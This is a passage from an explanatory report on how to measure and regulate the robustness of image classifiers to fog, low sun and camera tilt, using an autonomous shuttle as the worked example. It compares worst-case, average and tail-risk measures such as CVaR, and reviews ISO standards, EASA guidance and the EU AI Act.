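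Ford and colleagues give the three-dimensional figure only to show how the geometry changes. Applying it to sun elevation, visibility and camera roll is an inference, which assumes that the boundary is roughly flat and that the evaluator has put degrees and metres on a common scale. If the inference is right, most of the advantage that makes pixel attacks so effective disappears for the shuttle, because a search over these conditions can combine only three changes, while a pixel attack can combine more than 100,000 tiny ones that all push the same way.

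Worst-case and average accuracy can still differ widely when there are few parameters. The rotation tests of Engstrom and colleagues also had three parameters, yet the standard ImageNet network was only half as accurate under the full grid as under one random draw. But ten random draws per photograph were enough to produce about half of that drop, and the boundary was far from flat. An evaluator therefore can't use the formula to convert a failure probability in fog into a distance to the nearest failure.

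### Why the nearest failure can mislead

Some researchers measure a prediction's robustness by the smallest change to the input that would alter the answer. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that this measure is not valid for perturbations that arise by chance. Robustness to those depends on the total probability of all the changes that alter the answer, and the smallest change may account for only a small part of that total.

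For a flat boundary and noise that is equally strong in every direction, the two measures agree, because $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$ converts one into the other. Scher and Trügler then work out a case with a boundary shaped like a right angle, where the model gives one answer only if both inputs exceed their limits. If the two inputs have independent bell-curve errors, and the forecast values lie $u_1$ and $u_2$ standard deviations above the limits, the answer stays the same with probability

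$$\Phi(u_1)\,\Phi(u_2).$$

Suppose the shuttle's detector works only when visibility and sun elevation are both above certain limits, and the town has uncertain forecasts of both for two different hours. In the first hour, both forecasts are one standard deviation above their limits. If the forecast errors are independent, the detector has a $0.841^2$, or 71%, chance of working. In the second hour, the visibility forecast is only 0.8 standard deviations above its limit but the sun is far above its own, so the chance is 79%. The second hour is safer even though its forecast is closer to a failure, because only low visibility is likely to make the detector fail.

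Unequal uncertainty across parameters causes a similar problem. A detector that fails after a small change in camera roll may still be safe if the mount rarely moves. An evaluator can correct for this by measuring each distance in standard deviations, but changing the units can't correct for corners or curves in the failure boundary.

Scher and Trügler also tried both measures on a model that predicts fog at the airport in Graz, Austria. The model, a small network, used ten weather variables for the surrounding area to predict whether visibility at the airport would be below 10 kilometres. The weather data included ten alternative versions of each hour, and the spread among them reflected how uncertain the true weather was. From these versions, they estimated the uncertainty of each input and how errors in different inputs were correlated. They then drew random inputs from the estimated distribution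 and counted how often the prediction changed.

For many of the hours, the prediction almost never changed, and it did not change more than half the time for any hour. A forecaster could not have learned either fact from the distances to the nearest failure. The two measures also ranked some predictions differently on two standard test datasets.

The airport model uses numerical weather data, so it is not evidence about cameras in fog. Its visibility limit of 10 kilometres is also ten times the limit meteorologists use to define fog. Scher and Trügler count a prediction as robust if it stays the same, even if it was wrong to begin with. But they estimate uncertainty separately for each hour, which would suit the shuttle because its operator needs to know how far to trust the detector on a particular morning.

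They are too pessimistic in considering their sampling method suitable only for inputs with few dimensions. The error of a simple count does not depend on how many parameters each draw has. With many parameters, the hard part is knowing which distribution to draw from.

### Giving large losses more weight

Average accuracy treats a narrow miss and a confident mistake alike, and so does worst-case accuracy. Most intermediate measures instead start from the loss. Suppose an evaluator tests one photograph of a pedestrian under ten equally likely conditions and records these losses:

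$$0.1,\; 0.1,\; 0.1,\; 0.1,\; 0.2,\; 0.2,\; 0.2,\; 0.5,\; 1.5,\; 4.0.$$

With the usual loss for classifiers, a value of 0.5 means that the detector gave the pedestrian a probability of 61%, 1.5 means 22%, and 4.0 means 2%. If the detector reports a pedestrian whenever the probability is above 50%, it fails in the last two conditions, so the failure probability is 20%. The average loss is 0.7 and the worst is 4.0.

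Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, connect the average and the worst loss with a single formula. They raise each loss to a power $q$, take the average, and then take the $q$-th root:

$$\lVert L \rVert_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P}\big[L(\theta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

With $q=1$ this is the average loss. As $q$ grows, the largest losses count for more, and the result approaches the worst loss with nonzero probability. For the ten losses above, the result is 1.37 at $q=2$, 3.18 at $q=10$ and 3.91 at $q=100$.

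The formula needs a loss that varies by degree. If the evaluator records only 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the score for one image is $p_{\text{fail}}^{1/q}$, which carries no more information than the failure probability.

A large $q$ is hard to estimate from random draws, because they rarely include the few conditions that dominate the result. Rice and colleagues therefore shift the sampling gradually towards conditions with high loss. They draw the first condition from $P$, then draw later ones with probabilities proportional to $P(\theta)\,L(\theta)^t$, where $t$ rises in steps from 0 to $q$. Their estimate is the geometric mean of the losses at all the sampled conditions. When the loss has a gradient, the sampler uses it to move towards higher losses. Otherwise it takes random steps.

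The table compares three CIFAR-10 networks under pixel changes of up to 0.03. It gives the average score over the test images for each value of $q$, and the last column gives the loss under a strong attack. Lower numbers are better.

| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1000$ | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
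| Pixel-adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The network trained on random noise is the best of the three at $q=1$ and $q=10$, and the adversarially trained one is best at $q=100$ and above. An evaluator who reports scores at only one value of $q$ therefore partly determines which network ranks first. The choice is also hard to justify, because a value such as $q=50$ does not correspond to anything a town or a passenger would recognize.

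Rice and colleagues ran a second test with flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, small changes of scale and crops of up to four pixels. The results give some support to the inference about dimensions. For the standard network at $q=1000$, 500 plain random draws gave an estimate equal to 69% of the worst loss found, whereas under pixel noise the same number of draws reached only 7% of the loss under attack. The 69% figure is probably too high, because the worst loss came from a random search that may have missed harsher combinations. The ranking was also simpler in this test, with the network trained on random transformations doing better than the standard one at every value of $q$ and in the worst case.

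### Ignoring a small share of the conditions

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a measure whose setting is easier to interpret. They choose a small share $\rho$ of the perturbations to ignore, and count an image as a failure only if the model errs on more than that share. The resulting accuracy is

$$A_\rho = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,p_{\text{fail}}(x) \le \rho\,\big].$$

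The photograph with ten losses fails in 20% of conditions, so it passes if $\rho$ is 20% but not if it is 10%. With $\rho=0$, the measure is worst-case accuracy, except that failures with probability zero do not count.

Average accuracy limits how low $A_\rho$ can be. If the failure probability averaged over all images is $\bar p$, at most a share $\bar p/\rho$ of the images can have a failure probability above $\rho$. A detector with 99.8% average accuracy must therefore have an $A_\rho$ of at least 90% at $\rho = 2\%$. At $\rho = 0.2\%$ this guaranteed minimum drops to 0%, so a high average is no evidence of high worst-case accuracy.

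The choice of $\rho$ can also reverse a ranking. In the earlier comparison, detector A failed under 2% of conditions for every photograph, and detector B failed under all conditions for 5% of the photographs. At $\rho=3\%$, A scores 100% and B scores 95%. At $\rho=1\%$, A scores 0% and B still scores 95%.

For losses, the same rule reports the smallest value that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$, known in finance as the value at risk. In the list of ten, it is 1.5 if the evaluator ignores the worst 10% of conditions and 0.5 if they ignore the worst 20%. Both figures would stay the same if the largest loss were 40 instead of 4, because the size of the ignored losses doesn't affect the result.

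### Conditional value at risk

Value at risk is hard to use in training, because it can jump or stay flat as the model changes slightly. Robey and colleagues replace it with conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of conditions:

$$\text{CVaR}_\rho(L) = \min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\big[\max(L(\theta)-\alpha,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

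The best $\alpha$ is the value at risk, and the second term adds the average amount by which the worst losses exceed it. For the worst 20% of the ten conditions, $\alpha$ can be 1.5. Only the loss of 4.0 exceeds that, by 2.5, so the expectation is $2.5/10 = 0.25$ and CVaR is $1.5 + 0.25/0.2 = 2.75$. This equals the average of the two worst losses, 1.5 and 4.0.

| Measure for the ten losses | Value |
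|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 |
| $q$-norm, $q=2$ | 1.37 |
| $q$-norm, $q=10$ | 3.18 |
| Value at risk, ignoring the worst 20% | 0.50 |
| Value at risk, ignoring the worst 10% | 1.50 |
| CVaR, worst 30% | 2.00 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 2.75 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 4.00 |
| Worst case | 4.00 |

Value at risk ignores the worst 20%, so it leaves out the loss of 4.0 and gives a lower figure than the average, although it is meant to be stricter. CVaR is the better of the two for the town because it can never fall below the average and it rises if any of the worst losses gets worse.

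CVaR is also useful when the probabilities of weather conditions are uncertain, because it equals the highest average loss under any distribution that makes no condition more than $1/\rho$ times as likely as $P$ does. In the list of ten, a limit of five times allows a probability of 50% each for the losses of 1.5 and 4.0, which again average 2.75. A town that believes its weather records could understate the probability of any condition by a factor of up to five therefore has a reason to choose $\rho$ = 20% when it reports CVaR. Wang and colleagues similarly report the lowest accuracy over a set of possible distributions, but the town's set is based on its judgement of how wrong its records could be.

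Robey and colleagues apply CVaR to each image separately, so every photograph has its own worst conditions. Since fog affects the whole street at once, the shuttle's evaluator should first average over the photographs for each condition, then average the worst share of those results. The evaluator should also average the share of pedestrians missed, or the speed at which the shuttle would hit someone, instead of the classifier's loss, which is a poor guide to harm because it measures how confident the detector was in a wrong answer.

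Suppose the detector misses 5% of pedestrians in the worst 1% of the shuttle's 4,000 hours and 0.1% in the rest. The average miss rate is about 0.15%. CVaR at 1% is 5%, which means the detector misses one pedestrian in 20 during the 40 worst hours of the year. The evaluator should identify those hours with one set of tests and measure the miss rate with another. If the same tests were used for both, hours with unlucky results would be more likely to count as the worst, and the CVaR estimate would be too high.

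### How much a small exemption changes

Robey and colleagues trained networks to minimize CVaR under random pixel changes of up to 8/255. For each image, the method draws random changes, finds the threshold $\alpha$, and trains only on the losses above it. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network classified correctly.

| Training | Unchanged | Random noise | At least 99% of noise draws | Attack |
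|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4 | 91.3 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| Pixel-adversarial | 84.4 | 84.2 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| CVaR | 93.8 | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

The same CVaR-trained network scores 88.6% if it may fail on 1% of the random changes and 0.7% if it may not fail on any. It keeps nearly all of the standard network's accuracy on unchanged images and scores highest of the three at the 99% level, so it is clearly the best choice if nobody is attacking and a 1% failure rate is acceptable. It gives no protection against an attacker, and a shuttle would need a failure rate $\rho$ far below 1%.

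Robey and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this gain. In a simple model with two classes and a flat boundary, a fully robust classifier has to allow for a shift of the full permitted size $\varepsilon$. If the classifier may ignore a share $\rho$ of the perturbations, it only has to allow for a shift up to the distance where a flat cut would leave that share on the far side. They prove that for any $\rho$ above zero, the loss in accuracy shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows.

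The result depends heavily on the number of dimensions. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and $\rho=1\%$, the classifier has to allow for a shift of only about 4% of $\varepsilon$. With three dimensions, the shift is 88%. If perturbations of weather parameters behave like this simple model, exempting the worst 1% of conditions would make the detector's task only slightly easier. Researchers have achieved robustness to 99% of pixel noise with little sacrifice, but the town therefore shouldn't expect the same for weather.

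### What worst-case training does to failure probability

Developers often train on worst-case changes in the hope of making a model more reliable in general. Zhang and colleagues tested this on seven image datasets in their PRBench benchmark. Their main finding was that, in most cases, training against attacks raised probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose, an improvement they describe as coming "for free". The finding favours worst-case training even though one of the benchmark's authors, Zhao, is a critic of worst-case testing.

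Their representative example is a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. When random noise changed each pixel by up to 0.12, the standard network's answers stayed the same 47% of the time and the adversarially trained network's 95% of the time. On unchanged images, however, the adversarially trained network was 83.8% accurate, compared with 94.9% for the standard network.

PRBench calculates the survival rate only for images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying this rate by accuracy on unchanged images also accounts for the images that the network misclassifies without noise, and gives the percentage of all cases in which the network is right both with and without the noise.

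| Training | Unchanged | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.08 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 44.6 |
| Random uniform noise | 94.2 | 93.3 | 85.6 | 66.4 |
| Random Gaussian noise | 93.3 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 79.6 |
| Pixel-adversarial | 83.8 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |

At noise of 0.03, about the limit that the developers used in training, the adversarially trained network makes more errors than the standard one because its loss of accuracy outweighs its gain in robustness. It makes fewer errors only in stronger noise. By the break-even formula, adversarial training would reduce the total number of errors only if noise of up to 0.08 affected at least 53% of images, or if noise of up to 0.12 affected at least 24%.

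Training on random Gaussian noise did at least as well as this kind of adversarial training at every level in the table, and it lowered accuracy on unchanged images by only 1.5 points. The best adversarial method for this network, a variant introduced by Zhang and colleagues, lowered that accuracy by 7.3 points and reached about 83% in the strongest noise, slightly better than Gaussian training. Adversarial training is clearly better under attack. The adversarially trained network in the table kept 46% accuracy, while the standard network and the one trained on uniform noise both fell to zero.

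These figures undermine Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that developers may have little practical need for training methods aimed at probabilistic robustness. Training with simple random noise can be the better choice when nobody is attacking, and it took 3 seconds per round instead of 30. PRBench can also miss rare failures, because it draws only 100 noise patterns per image. An image with a failure probability of 3% has about a 19% chance of passing as one that fails at most 1% of the time.

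### Giving extreme examples less weight

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) try to reduce the probability of failure by making adversarial training less extreme. They generate a misleading version of each training image by combining gradient steps with random ones, so that the results vary instead of all approaching the worst case. They then weight each example by $e^{-\beta L}$, where $L$ is its loss, so that examples with very large losses have less influence. The method is based on a proof that lowering the average loss under random noise raises a lower bound on probabilistic robustness.

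They compared it with six established methods of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, and tested random pixel noise at four strengths. Their method had the highest survival rate in every comparison. For the larger of two networks on CIFAR-100, 67% of answers survived the strongest noise, compared with 59% after standard adversarial training, but accuracy under attack fell from 24% to 17%. On CIFAR-10, the smaller network's survival rate rose from 77% to 81%, while its accuracy under attack fell from 46% to 33%. Among networks that have all had some adversarial training, better resistance to random noise can therefore come with worse resistance to attack.

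None of this recovered the accuracy that networks lose on unchanged images through adversarial training. The larger CIFAR-100 network scored 50% with the new method and 70% with ordinary training. The survival rates are higher than the accuracies, so they presumably leave out images that the network gets wrong without noise, as PRBench does. If so, the new method would make fewer errors than ordinary training only if the strongest noise affected more than about 41% of images.

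It is also unclear how much the weighting contributes. At Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir's illustrative value of $\beta = 0.001$, an example whose loss is higher by 10 gets a weight only 1% lower. They report that removing the weights reduced the larger CIFAR-100 network's survival rate in the strongest noise from 67% to 64% but made no difference for the smaller network. Without repeated training runs, the reduction could be partly chance.

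### Pixel noise and fog

All of these training comparisons used pixel noise, which changes each pixel separately. Fog reduces contrast across the whole picture, and training that helps with one may not help with the other. Ford and colleagues tested this with the corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. Training an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise raised its accuracy under such noise from 40% to 68%, and its average accuracy over the corruptions they could run from 45% to 53%. But its accuracy fell from 60% to 54% in fog and from 45% to 39% under reduced contrast.

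Training against pixel attacks had the same side effect. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 86% to 55%. It also lowered accuracy in severe fog, although it helped with noise and blur. A town concerned mainly with fog would not have seen the loss in fog from an average over many corruptions, or from a worst-case score for pixel changes, which improved.

Even a much smaller mismatch than that between noise and fog can lower accuracy. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained ImageNet network classified 57% of images correctly under the most severe Gaussian noise. It classified only 10% correctly when they used the benchmark's published copies, which had the same kind of noise but had been JPEG-compressed, a difference people can hardly see. The shuttle's evaluator should therefore test the detector on images in the format the camera delivers.

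Worst-case training can help when the perturbations in training match those in use, as Engstrom and colleagues found for rotation. The experiments described here include no comparable result for the shuttle's combination of fog, low sun and camera roll. If the manufacturer offers the town a detector that is more robust to pixel noise, the town should ask for its accuracy in clear weather and in fog, before and after the change.

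## What standards and law ask of the evaluator

The town may also have to satisfy an insurer or a regulator, and a standard or a law could determine whether it must use search or sampling. Neither the main international standards on robustness nor the EU's AI Act requires evaluators to search for the worst natural condition. But some of their wording, read literally, would require a perfect worst-case score, while other provisions make sense only if the evaluator knows how often failures occur.

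### Formal proof over a bounded domain

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods, which use mathematics to try to prove that a program has a given property. The result can be a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

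Part 2 covers conditions that change "naturally or adversarially" and uses the same methods for both. It opens with natural examples, such as a patient who lies slightly differently in a second scan, or a self-driving car whose cameras operate in changing weather and light.

Another example is close to the shuttle's camera roll. The evaluator takes a photograph that the network correctly labels as a car and tries to prove that the label stays the same at every rotation within 5 degrees:

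$$f(T(x;\theta)) = y \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

An image must meet the same condition to count towards worst-case accuracy. A proof is stronger than a grid search because it also covers the angles between the grid points, but it holds only for that one photograph. Part 2 calls this a local property. A global property holds for every possible input, but developers can rarely state one for images, because a pixel value has no meaning on its own.

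Fog is harder to handle than rotation because the evaluator needs an exact mathematical description of how it changes the pixels. Part 2 allows "proxy specifications" for environmental conditions. The town's evaluator might prove that the detector still finds a pedestrian after any uniform loss of contrast up to 30%. That proof would cover only contrast, so its value for fog would depend on how closely the contrast loss matches the effect of fog. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network became less accurate in fog, which is a reason to check the match before relying on it.

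The evaluator can also look for the largest set of conditions over which the model's answer stays the same. For the shuttle, this could give the lowest visibility at which the detector provably works on each photograph. That figure is more useful to the town than a pass or fail at 50 metres, because the town can compare it with its weather records.

None of this requires anyone to use formal proof to test robustness to weather. Part 2 sets rules for evaluators who have chosen formal methods, and one rule is to define the domain over which they claim a result. It also covers systems that act in unpredictable environments, for which the clause "Reachability criterion" expresses the result as the probability of reaching a given set of states, such as collisions.

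### The draft standard on statistical methods

Part 3 is more relevant to a town that can only run the detector and count errors. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". Read literally, that is a worst-case standard with no limits on $\Theta$, but the requirements that follow are much narrower. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

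The clause "Robustness assessment during the life cycle" begins with the perturbations the system is "likely to encounter". Under "Inception", developers should describe the type, variability and intensity of these perturbations, and shall justify their thresholds. Under "Verification and validation", evaluators shall consider each perturbation separately where possible, and shall test "meaningful combinations". The draft does not define "meaningful". Low sun with thick fog would surely qualify, but an evaluator could leave out a midsummer noon sun in the north.

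The draft counts outliers and rare events as part of in-domain robustness if they belong to the intended domain, although "likely to encounter" might seem to exclude them. It also puts adversarial robustness in that category, so it does not separate accidents from attacks as Gilmer and colleagues do. The draft does not specify how much weight a rare event should get.

The table lists five of the draft's methods, with the kind of score that each produces.

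| Method | What the evaluator reports | Kind of score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Difference in performance between normal and perturbed data | Usually average |
| Targeted assessment | Share of test cases that fail | Depends on what counts as a test case |
| Separability metrics | Lower bound on the smallest change that alters the answer | Worst case, for comparing models only |
| Statistical reliability engineering | Probability of violating a robustness property | Failure probability |
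| Adversarial robustness | Error rate under perturbations of a fixed maximum size | Worst case |

For statistical reliability engineering, the draft cites methods from Webb et al. and Tit et al., including multi-level splitting. The system passes if its estimated probability of failure is below a critical value the evaluator set beforehand. For adversarial robustness, the draft suggests gradient attacks, including the fast gradient sign method. Gradient attacks are a poor choice for camera roll, because in the rotation experiments gradient search missed most of the failures that grid search found.

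Under targeted assessment, an evaluator could claim to follow the draft while measuring either average or worst-case accuracy, depending on what counts as one test case. The share of cases that pass is average accuracy if each case is one photograph in one condition, and worst-case accuracy if each case is one photograph under all 26,840 combinations on the grid.

Evaluators also choose the thresholds. The draft requires them to set each one before the assessment, based on the task, the domain and existing good practice, but it gives no figures. They may divide the data into regions if they justify the division. Suppose the shuttle meets fog with visibility below 1,000 metres for 2% of its running time, and thick fog below 100 metres for 0.1%. The detector is right 60% of the time in thick fog and 99% of the time otherwise. Compared with clear air, its accuracy is about 2 points lower across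 all fog and 39 points lower in thick fog. If the threshold is a maximum drop of 5 points, the detector passes if the evaluator treats all fog as one region and fails if thick fog is a separate region.

The critical probability raises a similar problem. If the evaluator sets it at 10 in 100,000, the detector's failure under combined fog, low sun and roll is acceptable when the three conditions are treated as independent, because its estimated probability is 2 in 100,000. Including dawn fog in the calculation raises the estimate to 24 in 100,000, which is over the limit. The draft requires representative data, which favours the higher estimate, but it does not explain how to model the dependence between conditions.

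Under the draft's definition, robustness does not have to come from the network alone. An operator can take over when the system detects a condition it cannot handle, in which case the evaluator tests whether the system detects that condition reliably. A shuttle that stops in fog too thick for its camera could meet the definition if it detects the fog in time.

ISO/IEC closed voting on the draft on 28 April 2026. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December, so the details may still change.

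### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in medical devices or law enforcement. In the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's weaknesses, and it names adversarial examples.

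*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) concludes that the two paragraphs divide threats by intent, with robustness in paragraph 4 covering unintentional causes and cybersecurity in paragraph 5 covering deliberate ones. Under this reading, a shadow from a tree comes under paragraph 4, and the same shadow from a board put up to fool the camera comes under paragraph 5. This supports the critics' view that a test should depend on whether an attacker is present. However, the division is not a settled principle of EU law, since the 2019 Cybersecurity Act covers both kinds of cause.

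Paragraph 4 does not obviously cover ordinary weather. Fog is not an error or a fault, and it is an inconsistency only loosely, in that it differs from clear air. The Act's introductory recitals also mention "unexpected situations", but recitals are not strictly binding. Nolte and colleagues match the legal term to what researchers call non-adversarial robustness, which includes noise and shifts in the data. Their reading is the sensible one, because otherwise the Act would regulate glare caused deliberately more clearly than glare from the sun.

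The phrase "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4 could support defenders of worst-case testing. Paragraph 1 requires only an "appropriate level" of robustness, but Nolte and colleagues argue that paragraph 4 specifies what "appropriate" means. They also observe that paragraph 5 lacks the words "as possible", so the wording is stricter for accidents than for attacks. They suggest this is because unintentional causes are mostly within the provider's control. This explanation suits a software fault better than fog, since a provider can't control the weather, though it can decide in which weather its product may operate.

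Other articles limit how far the duty goes. Under Article 8, what the requirements demand depends partly on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9, on risk management, allows a residual risk if it is low enough. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A worst-case accuracy of 90% measures neither, so a provider cannot use it alone to show that the residual risk is acceptable. The provider can assess that risk from the probability of failure and the harm per failure.

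Article 9 also requires providers to identify foreseeable risks before estimating them. A search is suited to identifying risks and random sampling to estimating them, so providers have a reason to use both, although the Act prescribes neither.

Nolte and colleagues also point out that Article 15 applies to whole systems, while most research tests single models. They recommend assessing each component and then combining the results. This could be unsafe for natural conditions, because glare can blind two cameras at once, so the evaluator has to test the cameras together in the same light.

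### A vague duty and missing standards

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) criticize Article 15 for setting a general goal without parameters, metrics or acceptable thresholds. They argue that "robust" means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which changes. The answers depend on the use, the data and the model. They warn that without more guidance, providers may choose arbitrary tests and comply only superficially.

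Tamponi and colleagues argue that similar systems need very different tests, and their main evidence is a comparison of two studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. One study tested a kidney cancer network with six kinds of adversarial attack. The other trained a tuberculosis network on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. But the kidney network also learned from one source of images and was applied to images from another, so it could have needed both tests. The comparison is better evidence that researchers choose different tests than that the two uses require them.

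That weakens the illustration but not the criticism, since Tamponi and colleagues worry about the free choice of tests. In the lawmakers' defence, a single threshold for X-rays, face recognition and traffic cameras would also be arbitrary, and the Act leaves the details to technical standards. Tamponi and colleagues accept this arrangement. They propose general standards for shared terms and separate standards for each field that list the relevant perturbations and suitable tests. They doubted that Part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029 would be specific enough, and the draft, which appeared weeks later, shows they were right about thresholds.

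The missing details matter because the Act presumes that a provider following a "harmonised" standard, meaning a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, complies with the corresponding requirement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness and cybersecurity as separate items in the Commission's request for such standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only a standard on quality management had been published.

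An evaluator can read proposed European criteria for attacks such as adversarial stickers, but not yet for natural conditions such as fog. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards institute, lists a June 2026 draft of the cybersecurity standard, which covers adversarial examples. For robustness, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists no draft, only a project that began on 4 August 2026. Following Part 2 or Part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029 is good evidence of care, but it does not create a presumption of compliance.

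Partly because of these delays, the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as some in employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

Even then, Article 15 will probably not bind the shuttle's manufacturer directly. The Act leaves road vehicles and civil aircraft largely to their own approval rules, and the Commission must take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it adds AI provisions to those rules. Vehicle industry standards matter more for the town.

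### Road vehicles and aircraft

ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses hazards that vehicles cause even though nothing in them has broken. A detector that misses a pedestrian in glare is a typical case. The standard calls the glare a triggering condition. It excludes cyberattacks, which have a separate standard, and therefore covers natural perturbations without assuming that an adversary chose them.

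The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to show that the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptably low and that unknown hazardous scenarios are rare enough. Engineers can test a known hazard, such as a sun 4 degrees above the horizon, by building tests around the triggering condition. To find unknown hazards, they need tests that do not depend on their expectations, such as long drives or randomly chosen scenarios.

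This scheme uses both search and sampling. When a search finds that the detector fails at a particular combination of sun, fog and roll, that combination becomes a known hazard. The developers can then repair the fault, restrict the ODD, or show that the combination is too rare to create an unreasonable risk. Random sampling gives an upper limit on the hazards that nobody has found. The developers can stop testing when the remaining risk meets criteria they set and justified in advance, even if worst-case accuracy is below 100%.

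ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts this approach and the industry's standard for equipment faults to AI components. Developers derive safety requirements for the component from those for the vehicle, then use evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A requirement for the shuttle might limit how often the detector misses a pedestrian for 15 frames in a row. Both worst-case and average results can serve as evidence, but the developer has to explain how each relates to harm on the road.

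The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more explicit about rare conditions. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, distinguishes edge cases, in which one parameter of the ODD has a rare value, from corner cases, in which at least two do. Thick fog at midday would be an edge case for the shuttle, and thick fog with a badly tilted camera would be a corner case. EASA expects developers to verify that a trained model is stable across the whole ODD and robust in adverse conditions.

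EASA's phrase "the whole ODD" comes closer to worst-case testing than anything in the draft of Part 3. But EASA also expects developers to consider what risk remains after this work, and to add another layer of protection if that risk is too high. EASA's paper is guidance, and it contains nothing as specific as the required search for the critical gust. Regulators could write a similar rule for sun elevation or visibility, but hardly for the arrangement of raindrops on a lens.

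### What a test report should state

Evaluators choose the conditions, the measure and the threshold, so readers can judge a result only if the report includes those choices. The table gives an example for the shuttle's three-condition failure.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Sun elevation 0 to 60 degrees, visibility 50 to 2,000 metres, roll within 5 degrees of level; source of each limit; combinations left out and why |
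| Distribution | Three years of weather and shuttle logs, with sun, fog and roll kept together; ten separate mornings of thick fog with low sun |
| Search method and budget | Grid of 26,840 combinations on each of 1,000 photographs, or 26.84 million runs; grid with half the spacing on 50 photographs |
| Failures found | Every photograph fails when the sun is below 8 degrees, visibility below 120 metres and roll above 2 degrees; confirmed on the route with a dummy |
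| Estimated frequency | 0.003% to 0.216% of encounters, or about 2 to 130 a year |
| Threshold, set before the test | At most 0.1% of encounters |

The detector in this example has a worst-case accuracy of 0%, because it fails on every photograph under at least one perturbation in the set. Its average accuracy is between 99.78% and 99.997%. Either score alone would be misleading, and even with both, the town would need a description of the failure to know that it should check the camera mount.

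The report should also distinguish the share of the grid that fails from the estimated frequency of failure. The failure covers 96 of the 26,840 combinations, or 0.36%. This is above the top of the estimated range because thick fog makes up a far larger share of the grid than of actual weather. A reader who took 0.36% as the probability of failure would expect about 215 failures a year.

In this case the result is inconclusive, since the threshold of 0.1% lies inside the estimated range. ISO/IEC's draft covers a system whose violation probability is below the threshold, but not an estimate whose range includes it. The evaluator should report the uncertainty instead of picking a value from the middle of the range. With weekly inspections of the camera mount, the top of the range would drop to about 0.007%, so the detector would pass.

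The draft already requires evaluators to document the domain, the thresholds and how they selected or generated the data, but not how many conditions they tried on each image. This number matters most when they report no failures, because finding none in ten random draws per photograph is much weaker evidence than finding none in a full grid.

Evaluators should break down results by the groups of people in the photographs as well as by weather. Nolte and colleagues note that the AI Act's documentation rules call for accuracy figures for the specific groups on whom a system will be used. For the shuttle, such figures could show that a detector works in all weather but misses wheelchair users.

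Finally, the report needs a date, the detector's version and a list of changes that would make the results out of date, such as a software update, a new camera mount or an evening timetable. The draft requires evaluators to keep collecting representative data once a network is in use and to check it against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. For the shuttle, the first check should come before the autumn fog.
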